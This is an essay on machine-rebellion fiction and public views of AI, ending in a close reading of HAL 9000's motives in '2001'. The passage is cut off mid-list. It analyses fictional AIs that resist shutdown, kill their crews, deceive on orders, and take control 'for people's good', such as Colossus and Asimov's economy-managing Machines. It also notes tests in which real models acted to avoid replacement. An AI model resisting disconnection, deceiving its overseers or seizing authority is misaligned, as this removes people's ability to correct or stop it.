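# Fictional machine rebellion, HAL 9000 and the public perception of AI

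## AI as an idea before the technology worked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people normally need intelligence to do, such as using language, recognising objects or planning. For most of its history, the public met AI mainly in novels, films and magazine articles, and in many of the best-known stories an artificial being turns on the people it is supposed to serve. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), became the usual shorthand for such stories. It is hard to settle whether they shaped what people think about AI or only gave people a name for a worry they already had.

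Public perception of AI covers what people outside the field believe AI is, what they expect it to do, and how they feel about it. A bookkeeper might believe a chatbot is a sort of calculator for words, with no mind, and expect it to take most bookkeeping jobs within ten years, yet enjoy using it. A pollster who asked her only whether AI makes her nervous would miss what she expects to happen to her profession. Her neighbour may believe the chatbot has a mind of its own, expect little to come of it, and dislike it anyway. A film can therefore change one of these parts of public perception without changing the others.

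### A name and a timetable

The belief that computers think is older than the name AI. *Conjoined Twins*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM on the origins of the field, traces it to the first designs. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described the parts of the modern computer with words borrowed from biology, including neurons, organs and memory. In the first popular book on the new machines, *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think* (1949), Edmund Berkeley told readers that computers would soon match the human brain and eventually surpass it. He counted a machine as thinking if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper-tape readers. Alan Turing's 1950 paper proposed a much harder test, in which the computer has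 to pass for a person in a written conversation. Turing thought educated people would take another fifty years to accept talk of thinking machines.

"Artificial intelligence" was the name of a goal from the start. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues used it in August 1955 in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that one could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and they thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one major problem, such as language or self-improvement. They also wrote that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, not the speed or memory of the machines. That diagnosis has aged badly, for reasons discussed below. The 1956 workshop gave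 the field its name and is usually treated as its beginning. According to Communications of the ACM, it also narrowed what counted as thinking to hard things such as forming concepts or using language, which excluded a computer working through a payroll.

Researchers soon began predicting when the goal would be met. Herbert Simon, who had co-written one of the first reasoning programs, predicted that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the line to 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960 and thinks its reputation as hype is partly undeserved. In the same passage, Simon said people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so the forecast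 was more about what machines could technically do than about whom they would replace. Marvin Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which is harder to interpret as a modest claim.

General magazines covered AI for readers outside the field. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, written for Fortune, Burck (1964) stressed the "colossal job" that remained. Other journalists were less careful. In 1970 Life magazine called Shakey, a wheeled robot in California, the first "electronic person", and attributed to Minsky a forecast that machines would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Readers in 1970, two years after *2001* came out, could therefore find something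 like HAL in a news photograph as well as at the cinema, so it is hard to attribute their beliefs to film alone.

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four signatories of the Dartmouth proposal, said in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it was more than 50 years away.

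By then the disappointments had begun. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work. In Britain, the Lighthill report of 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Many programs of the period worked on small demonstrations but failed on larger problems, because each added element multiplied the number of possibilities to search. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay evidently written around 2000. Researchers coined the phrase "AI winter", for a collapse of interest and money, in 1984, during a new boom, to warn colleagues against promising too much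 again.

### Programs that worked and lost the name

AI technology was in practical use by the 1980s, although people often say that AI was only conceptual until a few years ago. The boom of that decade rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and some of them were worth what they cost. One called R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Spam filters learned from examples which messages were junk, online shops recommended books based on what other customers had bought, and banks used software to detect fraud from irregular spending.

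Few people called any of this AI, or at least they stopped once it worked, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. According to American Heritage, most people concluded after the chess match that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation. Communications of the ACM describes the same change in views of route planning. In 1968, Shakey's programmers published a method for it that became standard and was closely related to an earlier one from outside AI. People have since come to agree that the task needs no intelligence. The evidence for the AI effect is mostly recollections by writers who followed the field, not surveys of what people call technologies such as spam filters.

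There was a decent reason for the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a technique AI once it works, though some see it as plain stubbornness. Early researchers hoped that a technique for one intellectual task would carry over to the rest, and mostly it did not. Deep Blue could only play chess. HAL plays chess, holds a conversation and runs a spacecraft, and nobody could buy or visit a machine with that range. It is therefore fair to call general-purpose AI before the 2020s "only conceptual", but not AI techniques, many of which already worked. Because these successes were no longer called AI, the public mostly met the name in forecasts and fiction.

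### Compute, data and algorithms

A change of method eventually produced general-purpose systems. The builders of an expert system write down its rules, whereas machine learning developers give a program examples and let it adjust its own internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". The data are the examples, and the algorithm fixes the form of the program and the procedure for adjusting it. Computing power, or compute, limits how many parameters and examples the developers can use.

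The most successful form, the neural network, consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The idea was old by 2012. Researchers had built simple versions in the late 1950s, and in 1986 two papers showed how to train networks with several layers by working backwards from the error in the output. Even so, neural networks did not consistently beat rival methods. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a historian's account for the Computer History Museum, explains that they lacked web-scale data and graphics chips. The data arrived in 2009 with ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs that paid online workers had labelled by hand. Graphics chips were designed for video games, but they suit the repetitive arithmetic of training because they do many calculations at the same time.

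Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, built AlexNet on a computer with two graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. The network learned to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in 2012 and republished in 2017 (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), reports that the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses on 17% of test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

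Language took another five years, and the obstacle there was the algorithm. The standard networks for text were recurrent, meaning that they processed a sentence one word at a time and could not start on the tenth word until they had finished the ninth. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training time therefore grows in step with the length of the text, and extra chips do little to shorten it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, which instead marks each word with its position and compares every position with every other at once. This takes more arithmetic for long texts, since doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons, but a graphics chip can do that arithmetic in parallel. The new networks translated better than the old ones and took much less time to train.

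Some idea of the scale since then:

- **Compute.** Developers of the leading language models have used about five times more of it in training each year since 2020, a rise of roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).
- **Data.** For GPT-3, a text generator that the company OpenAI built in 2020, engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, CSET reports.
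- **Algorithms.** *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance needed that much less calculation.

The last figure seems to depend heavily on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and surveyed the literature for the rest. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder appeared only when they extrapolated to large training runs, and most of that came from replacing recurrent networks with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. The exact shares are uncertain because they are extrapolated from small networks. But if the pattern holds, inventing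 the transformer in 1956 would have been of little use, because researchers then had neither the computers nor the text to train a large one.

### Why November 2022

People who followed the field closely recognized the turning point in AI before the public did. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who later joined the Biden administration, dates the strongest technical signal to 2020. That year, a paper on "scaling laws" gave mathematical support to the hunch that more compute reliably improves performance. GPT-3 followed in May and could continue a news report or add a stanza to a poem in the poet's style, but it did not become widely known.

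OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). The release did not mark a technical advance, as the chatbot was built on a model from a series that had finished training early that year. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that staff had about two weeks' notice and that some were confused, because the company had spent the year preparing a stronger model, GPT-4. Competitors had similar chatbots. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided against releasing one called Sparrow, and Google was trying out another, LaMDA, in a test environment. According to the same report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on launch day that science fiction had been right about people talking to computers in ordinary language.

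The highest bet in an OpenAI office pool was that ChatGPT would have 100,000 users in its first week, according to a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. It passed a million within five days. By January it had reached 100 million by some estimates, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) noted.

A history of public opinion on AI can reasonably draw a line at the end of 2022 and date "capable systems", meaning AI that ordinary people can use for a wide range of tasks, from the same moment. Someone answering a survey in 2015 had to judge AI from stories, news coverage and what their office computer could do. From December 2022 they could try ChatGPT themselves. But a Pew Research Center poll in March 2023 found that only 14% of American adults had done so, which means that surveys from those first months still mostly recorded the opinions of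 people who had not tried it.

As of late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems can work for long stretches on software, mathematics and scientific research with little supervision. Methods for making sure they do what their makers intend are still imperfect.

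## What counts as a machine rebellion story

A machine rebellion story is one in which an artificial being acts against the people it exists to serve. This excludes much frightening fiction. A killer robot that obeys a villain doesn't count because it is a weapon, and neither does the machine that keeps humanity alive underground in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), because it just breaks down. The remaining stories range from a slave revolt to a broom that will not stop fetching water. It helps to sort them by why the machine turns against people, because the reason determines what somebody should have done about it.

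### Why the machine turns

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which an island factory sells artificial workers to the whole world. The workers are living creatures made from a synthetic substance, and their name comes from the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. Helena, a visitor who pities them, persuades a scientist at the factory to make some of them more like people. Those robots come to hate their masters, and the uprising that follows kills everyone except one builder, whom the robots spare because he works with his hands as they do. The danger in the play comes from servants that can resent their servitude. People could respond by treating such beings justly or by never giving them feelings. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, interpret robots of this type as a picture of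 slave labour and racial discrimination. If they are right, the play may not be mainly about technology.

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), the machine turns on people although nobody has mistreated it. The US military puts a computer network, Skynet, in charge of its defences. Skynet becomes intelligent, decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that the operators had panicked and tried to switch it off, which makes the attack look more like self-defence. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), is a better example of pure malice. It has killed all but five people and keeps those five alive to torture them. In both cases, the danger is a machine with interests of its own and the power to act on them. The obvious remedy is to keep the machine away from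 weapons and make sure people can switch it off, although in *Terminator 2* the attempt to switch Skynet off triggers the war.

A machine can also harm its owner by obeying. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), which Walt Disney adapted for *Fantasia* (1940), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but does not know the words to stop it. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water and flood the house until his master returns and stops them.

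Isaac Asimov's robot stories are more technical versions of this plot. His robots follow three built-in laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair their protection against the heat. The selenium pool is dangerous to robots. The men give the order casually, which weakens the second law's effect, and Speedy's makers have strengthened the third because the robot was expensive. At a certain distance from the pool the two laws balance, so Speedy circles it. One of the men finally puts himself in danger by walking out into the heat, and the first law overrides the other two.

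The danger in these stories comes from the gap between what people ask for and what they want. Better instructions would help, as would a reliable way to stop the machine or a machine that understood what its owner meant. These stories fit the definition because it depends on what the machine does to the people it serves, though "rebellion" is a slightly odd word when the broom never disobeys. The people affected may be unable to tell excessive obedience from revolt.

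In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a supercomputer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it will end war and that people will obey it, and it imprisons its designer, Charles Forbin. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) groups Colossus with VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), and with the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). Williamson's robots, instructed to guard people from harm, forbid them to take any risk and operate on the brains of those who object. The danger in such a machine is that nobody can take back its authority, so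 the remedy is never to hand over power irreversibly. Giving it kinder aims would not help much, because its aims are already kind in a way.

These remedies conflict. Stricter obedience might have contained Skynet, but it would not have stopped the apprentice's broom, which was already following orders. A machine that acts on what people need instead of what they say would have prevented the apprentice's flood, but Colossus would probably describe itself the same way. Freedom is a reasonable response to the robots in *R.U.R.* but a reckless one to Skynet. Someone who says that AI will end "like in the films" therefore hasn't specified what they fear or what they want done about it.

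### Stories that fit badly

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the theme its name but only partly fits it. Victor Frankenstein assembles a living creature from parts of dead bodies, is horrified by it and runs away. Everyone the creature meets rejects it, and it kills Victor's brother, his best friend and his bride. It is not a machine, and Victor did not make it to serve anybody. Its motive is closest to that of the robots in *R.U.R.*, who also have a real grievance, but the creature's grievance is neglect, which more freedom would not have cured. On this reading, Victor's mistake was to abandon the creature, whereas people who use "Frankenstein" as a warning usually mean that he should not have made it.

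No machine rebels in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator reaches a country that long ago destroyed most of its machines, and the authorities confiscate his watch. They are following a treatise by a professor who held that machines evolve as animals do, only much faster, and that people already spend their lives tending them. According to Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, a critic's history of AI villains in film, Butler barely touched on the idea that machines might become conscious. That understates the treatise, in which the professor warns that machines with little consciousness now may develop much more later. Still, the professor expects people to drift into a comfortable dependence, like well-kept livestock. Machines would end up ruling people, as Colossus does, but without seizing power.

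The computer in *WarGames* (1983) threatens to start a nuclear war, like the one in *The Terminator*, but it has no grudge and no wish to survive. It is carrying out an instruction, like the enchanted broom in the sorcerer's apprentice. A teenager connects to a Pentagon machine that plans nuclear wars, thinking it belongs to a games company, and picks a game called Global Thermonuclear War. To win, the machine shows the command centre attacks that are not happening and starts working out the launch codes for real missiles. When the boy asks whether this is a game or real, it asks him what the difference is. He stops it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. Viewers could also blame the military, which earlier removes the officers from the missile silos because too many of them refused to turn their keys in a drill.

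*Ex Machina* (2014) fits three of the explanations. Nathan, who runs a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether his robot Ava has a mind. Ava wins Caleb's sympathy, uses his help to escape, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Her escape is a revolt because she is a captive, and self-defence because Nathan means to replace her with a newer model. It also completes the task he set her, since he reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out.

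The four reasons are better for classifying explanations than films, and viewers can disagree about which explanation is right. HAL is the most disputed case. *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robots in films, attributes HAL's violence to a desire to survive, while others blame its orders. The survey attributes VIKI's violence to a desire to evolve, although VIKI says that people need protection from themselves. Any count of why fictional machines rebel therefore depends on whose explanations it uses.

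### Asimov's quarrel with the Frankenstein complex

Asimov called the expectation that a created being will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex". In the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he explained that as a young reader he had tired of stories in which somebody builds a robot and the robot destroys its builder, and that he disliked their moral that some knowledge is better left alone. He saw robots as engineering products. Knives have hilts and electric wires have insulation, so he assumed that engineers would build safeguards into robots too, and he wrote the three laws to serve as those safeguards.

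As Osawa and colleagues point out, Asimov's laws of robotics are a narrative device, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* (1950) are about behaviour that nobody could predict from the laws alone. The stories would have been dull if the laws had simply made his robots safe. Asimov replaced the robot that hates its maker with one that follows its rules to an unexpected result. He went further in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the book. Machines that manage the world economy quietly damage the careers of their opponents so that they can keep ruling humanity for its own good, and Asimov's heroine approves.

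It is reasonable to expect engineers to fit safeguards if they know how to, but Asimov's argument assumes that they will know how. In his fiction, he could make the robots' laws reliable by writing that they were. Calling the fear a "complex" suggests that it is irrational, but whether it is depends on whether the safeguards work. A robot charter at Chiba University in Japan and a South Korean ethics charter nonetheless refer to Asimov's laws.

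### How often fictional machines rebel

Friendly machines have appeared in fiction for at least as long as hostile ones. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on four expert workshops in 2017 and 2018, the oldest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, where golden attendants faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Robby the Robot was a helpful character in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956) and defeated an evil supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* the following year. Later examples include R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, the rubbish-collecting robot WALL-E, and the Minds that run a contented society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

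People who write about AI in fiction tend to describe rebellion as the normal case. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* asserts that most screen stories about AI failure develop the theme of *The Terminator*, but this claim covers only stories of failure, and the paper gives no count. An essay in The Conversation (2024), based on a study of more than 50 films with human-level AI, reports that fear of AI stays remarkably constant from the 1950s onwards, with more positive portrayals in recent decades. The study is a close reading of selected films and does not give a rate of rebellion either.

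Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, covered much more ground. They surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a fear attached:

- the hope of living much longer, and the fear of losing one's humanity on the way
- the hope of a life without work, and the fear of becoming superfluous
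- the hope that machines will satisfy every desire, and the fear that people will stop needing each other
- the hope of power over others, and the fear of an uprising

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal describe four pairs of hopes and fears about AI, and control decides which half of a pair comes true. In the last pair, people hope AI will give them the power to defend their comfortable lives, and fear that it will turn on them. Skynet and Colossus fit this pair well, since both begin as national defence systems. The robots in *R.U.R.* fit less neatly, because their makers wanted to free people from work, and people in the play have already stopped having children before the uprising. The scheme is a useful reminder that rebellion is only one of the fears, but it doesn't show how many stories end in an uprising, and it describes stories from the English-speaking West.

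Osawa and colleagues worked with critics and a writer from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan to choose 115 AI systems from works published between 1912 and 2019. Of these, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays. Two experts scored each character on a five-point scale for traits such as friendliness to humans, consciousness, command of language and human shape, and their scores agreed closely. The team then used a statistical procedure to group characters with similar scores, and settled on four groups.

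| Group | Characters | Average friendliness (0 to 1) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.84 | Astro Boy, the robots of *I, Robot* |
| Helpers, such as vehicles | 26 | 0.56 | HAL 9000, the combat aircraft Yukikaze |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.82 | Skynet, Wintermute in *Neuromancer* |
| Limited machines | 18 | 0.58 | the Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

The average friendliness score across all 115 characters is about 0.73, so the typical AI in this collection is fairly friendly. The differences between the groups were not statistically reliable, and the averages can hide a lot, since Skynet is in one of the friendlier groups. Friendliness also differs from loyalty, so a guardian that locks people up out of concern for them might score quite well. The descriptions of the two less friendly groups are more informative than the scores. The limited machines often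 do damage because they are inflexible, and some of the helpers run out of control because of dilemmas in their orders, which makes them seem more like the sorcerer's apprentice than Skynet.

The sample cannot show how common rebellion is, though, because the experts selected for variety. Where several AIs were alike, they chose the original, so one robot uprising could represent many imitations.

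Saffari and colleagues come closest to counting rebellions directly. They collected 134 popular films with an IMDb score above 5 and tagged the 108 different robots in them. Of the 59 robots that worked as servants or assistants, ten (about one in six) were not loyal to their owners. Another group, about 15% of the total, left service during the story, but leaving need not involve violence. Andrew in *Bicentennial Man* (1999) asks for his freedom and spends the rest of the film trying to have the law recognise him as human. The one-in-six figure probably understates how threatening film robots are, since the survey classes Terminators as soldiers rather than servants, and a Terminator is also loyal to Skynet. About a third of the films dated from the five years before the survey and fewer than 6% from before 1980, so the figure is weak evidence of what audiences saw when *2001* was new.

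*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) is a much larger count of the reasons fictional machines decide badly. It used a language model to recall 13,058 decisions by robots and AIs in 783 works and label the causes of the bad ones. Misinterpreted instructions were the most common cause, at 14.8%, followed by "utilitarian calculation" (sacrificing some people for a greater total good) at 14.6%. Conflicting goals accounted for 11.9% and self-preservation for only 5.1%. No label for resentment or the wish for freedom made the top ten. If that is roughly right, machines like the broom and Colossus are far more common in fiction than machines like Skynet.

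The model's accounts of these stories may be unreliable because it worked from memory rather than from the texts. In one scenario, Skynet launches its missiles to protect life on the planet, but in the films it sees people as a threat to itself. An error like this turns a story about self-defence into one about ruling people for their own good, which is the distinction the labels should capture. The paper's best-known figure, that fictional machines chose as human judges would have wanted only 21.2% of the time, has an even narrower basis. Three people judged scenarios from six works, which include *R.U.R.*, *2001*, *The Terminator* and a philosophy book.

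Rebels seem to be a minority of fictional machines but a large share of the famous ones. The Royal Society suggests two reasons: stories need conflict, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which is how the *Terminator* series had reached its sixth film by 2019. None of these counts is weighted by audience size, and one *Terminator* film presumably reaches more people than dozens of novels about helpful robots.

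### Whether Japanese fiction is kinder to robots

According to the Royal Society, people in Britain usually picture an intelligent machine as the Terminator, while people in Japan picture Doraemon, a robot cat from the future who helps a schoolboy. It also says Japanese fiction tends to present AI as a friend or a tool and less often as a servant. These claims are based on the impressions of experts at workshops on English-language stories, and the Royal Society listed a proper comparison between cultures as work still to do.

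People who say the Japanese do not fear robots mostly cite Astro Boy, the robot boy whom Osamu Tezuka created in the 1950s. He fights for robots and humans alike, and at the end of the 1963 television series he gives his life to save the Earth. Anime News Network (2023) observes that even his enemies are not purely evil. In the MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, a writer who grew up in Japan adds that the city of Niiza has entered Astro Boy in its register of residents. In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2022) quotes, the same writer guesses that because Western countries practised slavery on an industrial scale, their fear of robots may be an old fear that the oppressed will rise up, perhaps with some help from Judaeo-Christian religion. This explanation suits *R.U.R.* fairly well, although Čapek's word for his workers came from serfdom in central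 Europe and not from the slave trade. It fits Skynet and the sorcerer's apprentice's broom less well.

The comparison is lopsided because Doraemon is a children's character. The fair American equivalent would be R2-D2 or WALL-E, who are just as lovable. Japanese stories also contain rebels. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that a government agency built for espionage becomes self-aware, escapes and asks for political asylum. Even the Doraemon series includes a film, *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth* (1993), in which robots imprison the humans who have come to depend on them. *Robot Ghosts*, a scholarly book on Japanese science fiction, treats Astro Boy as the first of many friendly robots that contrasted with Western images of dehumanisation, but describes the attitude behind them as "affectionate ambivalence".

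Japan's best-loved robots are certainly friendly, but nobody seems to have counted whether its fictional robots in general rebel less often than American ones. Osawa and colleagues came close to answering this. Their collection has 55 works from Japan and 52 from the United States, all scored for friendliness, but they report the averages by type of AI and not by country. Saffari and colleagues left out Japanese animation almost entirely and call the omission a huge drawback.

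## What HAL does in the film, and why

Viewers have blamed HAL's killings on a technical fault, a fear of being switched off, devotion to the mission, or two conflicting orders. At least one scene supports each explanation, so the order of events matters.

### The plot in order

HAL runs the *Discovery*, a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake while three scientists hibernate. In a BBC interview, which Filmsite transcribes, HAL tells the presenter that no 9000 computer "has ever made a mistake or distorted information". Later it beats Poole at chess.

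HAL then asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission. It mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the secrecy of the preparations, and the three scientists, who trained separately and came aboard already asleep. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew, and HAL agrees. Moments later, HAL announces that the AE-35 unit, a part that keeps the ship in contact with Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

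Bowman fetches the unit in a small pod but finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control replies that, according to its own 9000 computer, HAL has made a mistake, and HAL blames human error. The astronauts shut themselves in a pod so that HAL won't hear them and agree to disconnect HAL if the unit turns out to be sound, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

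When Poole goes outside to put the unit back, HAL takes control of his pod and kills him with it. Bowman sets out in another pod to recover Poole, leaving his helmet behind, and while he is away HAL turns off the life support of the three scientists. Bowman returns and tells HAL to open the pod bay doors, but HAL refuses. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes the dialogue in which HAL gives two reasons: the mission "is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and HAL knows that the astronauts were planning to disconnect it.

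Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules one at a time. HAL admits to some poor decisions, promises to do better, says it is afraid, and finally sings "Daisy Bell", which a real IBM computer had sung in 1961. A recorded briefing then plays. Bowman learns from it that the mission is to investigate a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards Jupiter, and that HAL had known this all along.

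Arthur C. Clarke wrote his novel of the same name alongside the screenplay and published it a few months after the film opened. In the novel, unlike in the film, the ship goes to Saturn, Mission Control tells the astronauts to disconnect HAL if it makes another mistake, and HAL kills the scientists by opening the airlocks while Bowman is trying to wake them.

### Four explanations

The film, the 1968 novel and Clarke's 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, support different accounts of HAL's motives, and people often mix them together.

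| Explanation | The 1968 film | The 1968 novel | The 1982 sequel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | HAL reports a false fault, and its twin on Earth disagrees | HAL's mistakes are a symptom of conflicting orders | As in the 1968 novel |
| Self-preservation | HAL refuses to let the astronauts disconnect it | HAL fears disconnection as if it were death | HAL accepts its own destruction to save a crew |
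| Protecting the mission | HAL calls the mission too important to risk | HAL has emergency orders to continue alone | No separate role |
| Conflicting orders | HAL has kept a secret, but nobody mentions a conflict | The narrator describes the conflict | HAL's designer diagnoses it |

The false fault report is the best evidence for a malfunction, but HAL may also make an earlier mistake in the chess game. According to Shmoop, a study guide that cites the chess programmer Murray Campbell, HAL calls one of its moves queen to bishop three when it should be queen to bishop six. Some viewers take this as a hint of trouble to come, or as HAL's way of checking whether Poole is paying attention. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) points out that the game copies a real one from 1910. Kubrick was a keen player and could have looked up the right move, but the error might still be a slip in the script.

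A fault doesn't explain the killings, because HAL carries them out competently and in a sensible order. Kubrick gave a more psychological explanation in *The Film Director as Superstar*, telling Gelmis that HAL broke down emotionally because it could not face the proof that it made mistakes. This fits HAL's boast to the BBC and its insistence on human error. It doesn't explain the first mistake, though perhaps that needs no special explanation. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls HAL's supposed infallibility the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut that saves time at some risk of error. Dennett cites Alan Turing's remark that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent. On this view, HAL was wrong to believe its makers' mistaken promise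 that it would never err.

Self-preservation explains the killings much better. HAL harms nobody until it has read the astronauts' lips, it tells Bowman that it cannot allow them to disconnect it, and it pleads with him at the end. In the novel, HAL has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again. Dennett, imagining himself as HAL's defence lawyer, argues that Bowman's act is closer to putting someone in a coma than to murder, since he removes the memory modules without smashing them. But HAL may not have understood the difference, and a court might then accept self-defence. Self-preservation does not easily explain the fault report, which HAL makes before anyone has threatened it. In the sequel, HAL also agrees to stay on a doomed ship so that people can escape, which doesn't look like a simple instinct to survive. But Clarke wrote that scene fourteen years later, so it is weak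 evidence of what he and Kubrick had in mind in 1968.

HAL's other stated reason is the mission. HAL can complete it without the crew, as Garfinkel (1997) notes in *2001 Double Take*, while Bowman and Poole do not know its purpose. HAL could reasonably see its disconnection as the end of the mission. The two motives are hard to separate because a computer has to stay switched on to complete a mission, and the same problem arises in tests where real AI models acted to avoid replacement. The false alarm about the antenna that links the ship to Earth is also hard to explain this way, because it did nothing for the mission and gave the astronauts a reason to doubt HAL.

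The explanation based on conflicting orders comes mainly from Clarke. In the 1968 novel, mission planners have told HAL the real purpose of the voyage and ordered it to hide this from Bowman and Poole, which conflicts with its basic job of giving people accurate information. The narrator describes "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" and compares HAL with a neurotic who cannot see his own symptoms. This version also explains why HAL chose the antenna. The radio link with Earth had become a sort of conscience for HAL, and it wanted to break the link without admitting this to itself. The conflict leads HAL to make mistakes, but HAL kills only to defend itself, after those mistakes lead to the threat of disconnection.

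Clarke's sequel links the deaths more directly to the orders. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and concludes that the secrecy order contradicted HAL's purpose and made it paranoid. *2001*, a page from an online project about computers in film, quotes Chandra's complaint in the 1984 film of the sequel: "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie."

Nobody in Kubrick's film says that keeping a secret caused HAL's breakdown. The secret is in the film, though, and HAL reports the false fault straight after hinting at the secret to Bowman, which is decent evidence that it is bothering HAL. Early drafts of the script also included the order to withhold information, according to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, so Kubrick had an explanation available and left it out. He also cut all the planned narration, and he told Gelmis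 that some ambiguity was valuable because it let viewers fill in the experience for themselves.

The need to keep the mission's purpose secret does not easily explain why HAL kills the three scientists. Their separate training suggests that they already knew the purpose, in which case HAL had nothing to hide from them. The killings make more sense if HAL expected Bowman to wake them for help.

The novel's explanation fits the film best: the secret unsettles HAL, HAL makes a mistake, the astronauts decide to disconnect it, and it kills to prevent that. Kubrick's account has the same later steps but starts from wounded pride. The story's lesson depends on the cause. If contradictory orders were at fault, the mission planners should have noticed the contradiction. But if HAL would have resisted disconnection under any orders, they needed a way to switch it off that it could not block.

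### Why an empty ship satisfies both orders

The conflict of orders is simple enough to write out. Suppose HAL has three:

1. Tell every crew member the truth about the mission.
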